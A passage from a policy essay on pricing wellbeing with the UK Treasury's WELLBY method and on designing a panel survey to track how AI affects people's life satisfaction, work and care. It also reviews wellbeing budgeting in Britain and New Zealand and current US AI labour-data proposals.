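To forecast demand for regulation, a government needs to know how people's experiences of AI relate to the rules they later want. Marcinkowski, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Monitor Digital Working Society*, describe the third wave of a survey that could eventually show this. They found broad support for government intervention over AI's effects on jobs, but views on tax changes and limiting economic freedoms were much more mixed. Many employees reported little change in their own jobs and little fear of losing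 them. Worry about the future of human work in general was far more common.

That wave was the first to include questions about regulation, so nobody can yet check whether people's earlier worries predicted their later demands. Even if they did, ministers would learn only which rules would be popular, not whether a rule such as a tax on AI companies would reduce the harm.

### What a point of life satisfaction is worth

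For cost-benefit analysis, the UK Treasury has put an official price on wellbeing. A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction on the 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000:

value = change in life satisfaction × number of people × years × £13,000

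According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper*, the lower figure is meant to be consistent with the monetary value the government already puts on a year of good health. The upper figure comes from research on what people would pay for higher life satisfaction.

The price could apply to AI regulations as well as spending. Departments must follow HM Treasury's guide, *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), when they plan significant spending, and it also covers the appraisal of regulations.

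Suppose a council is thinking of buying AI monitoring systems for 1,000 people who each look after an elderly parent living elsewhere. A randomised trial finds that the systems raise the carers' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. Leaving aside inflation and discounting, the benefit is:

0.2 × 1,000 × 2 × £13,000 = £5.2 million

If the systems cost £3 million, they look like a good buy, but the parents may miss the visits that the systems replace. If their life satisfaction falls by 0.1 points on average, that loss is worth £2.6 million and the remaining benefit no longer covers the cost. The council would break even at an average loss of about 0.085 points, which the Green Book would call a switching value. A trial with 1,600 parents using the system and 1,600 without it could reliably detect only changes of about 0.2 points or more, so the council might still not know whether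 to buy.

National surveys could also miss a large loss. If AI lowered life satisfaction by 0.7 points for 5% of Britain's 55 million or so adults, the loss would be worth about £25 billion a year, but a survey of 10,000 people a year would probably not detect it.

The Treasury's comparison of methods gives some idea of how rough the price is. The WELLBY method valued the loss from water flooding inside a home at £42,172 per property, while a survey of what customers would pay to avoid it gave £32,869. For sewage flooding outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. The Treasury suggests part of the gap arises because the WELLBY figures are for floods that happened, while the survey asked about hypothetical risks.

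The Treasury's recommended monetary value for wellbeing covers only changes in life satisfaction, not changes in how worthwhile people find what they do or how they felt yesterday. The illustrator's lost pride would therefore be priced only if it lowered her satisfaction with life as a whole. Otherwise, officials should describe it alongside the priced effects, though ministers may give it no weight.

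The formula also sums everyone's gains and losses, so a policy that took 3.5 points from one translator and gave 0.1 points to each of 35 other people would add up to zero. The translator's loss would not show in the total, but a careful appraisal would reveal it, because the Green Book tells officials to consider who gains and who loses.

Finally, the Treasury has most confidence in effects measured by well-designed randomised trials or by events that resemble them, and much less in one-off comparisons between people who made different choices. Most studies of AI and wellbeing compare people who use AI with people who don't. Zhao and colleagues' randomised trial is an exception, but it found no significant change in general wellbeing. An official applying the formula to AI in late 2026 would have had few suitable estimates to use.

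### Has wellbeing evidence changed decisions?

British officials use the method. OECD's *The WELLBY Well‑being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* cites a 2022 government strategy on regional inequality, which estimated that raising life satisfaction in the lowest quarter of places to the national average would be worth £57 billion to £92 billion. Analysts from different departments also meet regularly as a Wellbeing Analysis Board. But including the estimate in the strategy does not show that it changed ministers' decisions.

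Carnegie UK's *Why wellbeing must drive government decisions* also doubts that departments make much use of such figures. The ONS planned to focus its quarterly reports on a smaller set of measures from November 2025. Carnegie judged the smaller set by whether departments would use it any more than the existing 60.

New Zealand went further than Britain. It published its first wellbeing budget in 2019. According to the OECD's *New Zealand's Living Standards Framework and He Ara Waiora framework*, officials used the Treasury's wellbeing dashboard to help draw up twelve possible priorities, which they cut to five after consulting experts and ministries. A 2020 law required the finance minister to state wellbeing objectives and explain how they had guided the budget. It also required the Treasury to report on the nation's wellbeing every four years.

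New Zealand's wellbeing budgeting requirements lasted six years. New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) recommended removing them, citing an assessment by Derek Gill that wellbeing budgeting had made no "appreciable practical difference" to major budget decisions, apart from a few small programmes. New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* (2026) repealed them from 1 July 2026. The finance minister, Nicola Willis, argued that a strong economy and better public services advance wellbeing anyway, according to New Zealand National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026).

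The Treasury was not neutral, since Willis had told it to prepare a bill on fiscal responsibility. Its own quality reviewers criticised it for consulting only within government, and most respondents to an earlier public consultation had supported wellbeing objectives. Still, Gill's finding is compatible with the OECD's account, because data can shape a list of priorities without shifting much spending.

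The law was also easy to satisfy without changing anything. In 2024 the new government declared that its existing goals were its wellbeing objectives. A trigger would be harder to sidestep because it ties a particular number to a particular response, but a government would then have more reason to repeal it.

There is even less evidence that time diaries have changed decisions. When BLS renewed the ATUS in 2025, it received 81 public comments, all supportive. The commenters Woods and Denton quote praise the survey's value to researchers and policymakers but don't name a decision it changed.

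Britain's Online Safety Act, which regulates social media and other online services, may be the closest precedent for AI regulation. Ofcom's *A feasibility study of using wellbeing metrics to evaluate outcomes* considers whether wellbeing data could show if the Act works. State of Life, the research organisation Ofcom commissioned, found that surveys on online safety lacked questions about life evaluation and advised Ofcom to add some to its own surveys. An AI regulator could avoid that gap by adding the questions before its rules took effect.

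### Current proposals mostly track jobs

Most American proposals concern employment. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts*, Congress attached a directive to the 2026 federal budget telling the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects, including jobs lost and created. Nine senators followed up with a letter suggesting three existing surveys where AI questions could be added.

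The most ambitious bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act, would require a regular survey of how people divide their time between work, caregiving, household production and other activities. Kelly (2026) explains in *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* that this would give the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) explicit legal backing. The bill would also require surveys that follow people for years and an annual report on AI and the workforce.

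It would do much less for measuring life outside work. Its time-use survey requirement covers only new technology in the workplace, so BLS could comply without asking whether a father used a chatbot for his daughter's homework. The long-term surveys would cover earnings, job stability and training, with no mention of wellbeing or meaning. They would recruit a new generation of participants only once every ten years.

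The Economic Innovation Group (2026), an American think tank, comes closer to the subject by proposing to ask people in the Current Population Survey what they use AI for and how they think it affects their work and home. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index of AI use by industry and region that would combine surveys with AI companies' records. The index could improve estimates of exposure to AI.

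*Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, recommends a dashboard of 31 indicators, including measures of subjective wellbeing and social cohesion. It argues that judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone would be "myopic". Like any overall measure, the dashboard could not show whether AI had caused a decline in wellbeing. Governments were still discussing the scope of formal negotiations in June 2026, according to the United Nations.

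*New Data for Measuring the Impact of New Technologies on People's Well-Being* (Zarnic, 2025) describes an OECD platform for studying digital technology across nine areas of life, including social connections and work-life balance. The platform relies partly on people who choose to take part, so it is better for learning which effects people notice than how common those effects are. The OECD's *How do people experience new technologies* (2025) reports that most people think digital tools strengthen their relationships. Zhao and colleagues' trial is a reason to be cautious about such self-reports.

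*The AI Century Study* describes the longest plan, in which AIR, an American research organisation, intends to follow children growing up with AI, and their families, for 100 years through surveys, interviews and official records. Governments should eventually learn a great deal from it about how AI affects childhood, but it won't suit those that need an answer before the next election. It would also leave out workers without children, such as some illustrators.

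### A survey designed for the purpose

A better survey would follow the same adults and would be large enough to detect modest harm in the groups most likely to suffer it. For a gap of 0.2 points in life satisfaction, with a standard deviation of 2, the number of people needed is:

people per group ≈ 2 × (2.8 × 2 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 1,600

This is the number needed to compare two groups once. But a government would want to know whether one group's satisfaction had fallen by more than another's, which involves four averages instead of two. That would take about 3,200 people per group with a new sample each year, or 1,600 if the survey returned to the same people and the correlation between their successive answers was 0.5.

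The survey could have three groups of this size: workers in exposed occupations, unpaid carers, and people who are neither. That makes 4,800 people. If a tenth of the remaining participants dropped out each year, the survey would need to start with about 7,300 to have 4,800 left after four years.

Choosing participants from a large existing survey that records occupations, and asking them a short question about care, would be cheaper than drawing a purely random sample. About 14% of Americans provide eldercare, so a random sample would need some 11,400 people to include 1,600 such carers. Researchers should assign workers to the exposed group by the job they held when the survey began, and keep interviewing them if they lose it. Otherwise typists who lost their jobs would drop out of the data when their answers mattered most.

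Each interview would begin with life satisfaction, before any mention of AI could influence the answer. The interviewer would then choose a few of the previous day's tasks at random and ask about each one:

- whether the person used AI for it
- how they felt while doing it
- how worthwhile it seemed
- how much worse the result would have been without them

Asking all these questions about the same task would distinguish cases that look alike in other surveys. A man who uses a reminder app for his mother's pills might find the task less stressful but also feel less needed. Separate questions would cover how he expects AI to affect him in future. Interviewers could also speak to his mother, with her permission.

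At each round, participants would fill in an online diary of one whole day, so researchers could see what people in each group did with any time AI saved them. Researchers can't learn much about one person's habits from a single day, but 1,600 diaries can show how a group's use of time has shifted.

Linking the answers to votes is harder. A sample of 4,800 people would average about eleven in each of the 435 US House districts, far too few to predict a local result. Researchers could group the districts into ten bands by exposure to AI, with about 480 participants in each, but they could still detect only differences of about 0.36 points or more in life satisfaction. They would learn more by asking participants whether they had voted, protested or signed a petition about AI, and checking which earlier answers predicted those actions.

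Even this survey would probably miss an effect as small as the loss of meaning in Nikolova and colleagues' slogan experiment.

### Cost, response rates and interference

Cost is the obvious objection, and BLS has already said it can't afford a larger ATUS. At £200 per interview, surveying 4,800 people twice a year would cost about £1.9 million. Using the Treasury's value for life satisfaction, a fall of 0.2 points among a million exposed workers would be a loss of £2.6 billion a year, so the survey would be worth its cost if it helped prevent 0.1% of that. But it can only do so by changing a decision, and New Zealand's experience is discouraging. Adding the questions to an existing panel such as Understanding Society would cost less, and the panel already has answers about life satisfaction from before ChatGPT.

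People have also become less willing to answer surveys, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Building a Future-Ready Evidence Base in the UK* describes sustained falls in response rates across advanced economies since the pandemic. In a panel survey, researchers know how people answered before they dropped out, so they can check whether unhappy people were more likely to leave. But they can't know whether someone left because she had just lost her job to AI. Paying people to stay helps, but makes the survey more expensive.

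Political interference is a more serious threat, since a government that promised to act on a measure would have a reason to weaken it. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of BLS after a poor jobs report. The UN group notes that many people it consulted warned against politically sensitive indicators, and a measure of discontent with AI is certainly one. Legal protection like that in the AI DATA Act would help, but New Zealand's law shows that a new parliament can remove it. The bill also doesn't set a funding amount, so a future Congress could keep the survey in law but underfund it. A government would find it harder to hide bad results if a university ran a similar survey alongside the official one.

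Indicators can also become less reliable once policy depends on them. If a fall in satisfaction triggered new rules, unions might encourage members to give low scores and employers might encourage high ones. Officials could raise the score by moving the questions, because Deaton found that answers depend on question order. A law fixing the questions and their order would prevent that. A life satisfaction question that doesn't mention AI is also harder to manipulate, because most people answering it won't know that their answers could trigger new rules.

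### Reducing harm or managing discontent

A government that knows who is angry about AI could help them or try to calm them down. Suppose a survey showed that insurance claims adjusters were becoming much less satisfied with their lives. Ministers could fund retraining or give adjusters a say in how employers introduce AI. Ministers could also pay for reassuring advertisements in the towns where most adjusters live, or delay an unpopular decision until after the election.

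These responses have the same value in WELLBYs if they change people's life satisfaction answers by the same amount. In Gans's model, the illustrator's work loses meaning when she believes a machine could nearly match it. A misleading campaign that convinced her otherwise would restore her satisfaction. If it raised illustrators' life satisfaction by 0.2 points, its benefit under the Treasury's formula would equal that of a policy that achieved the same increase by giving them real control over how publishers used AI.

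Forecasting backlash can also miss the people who suffer most, because they may not be the ones who cause trouble for a government. Americans dissatisfied with their lives are less likely to vote, and someone who spends all day looking after a parent has little time to protest. If ministers used the survey only to predict votes, they could rationally ignore these people. It would be better to base the threshold for a review on the size of the harm, whether or not it was likely to affect votes.

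The statistical office could reduce the risk of misuse by linking answers to districts itself and refusing to give ministers or parties figures for small areas. It could also publish the results to everyone at the same time, so that claims adjusters and carers could use them to press their case. A government could still choose advertisements over retraining, but the next round of the survey would show whether the adjusters' work had improved or only their opinion of AI.
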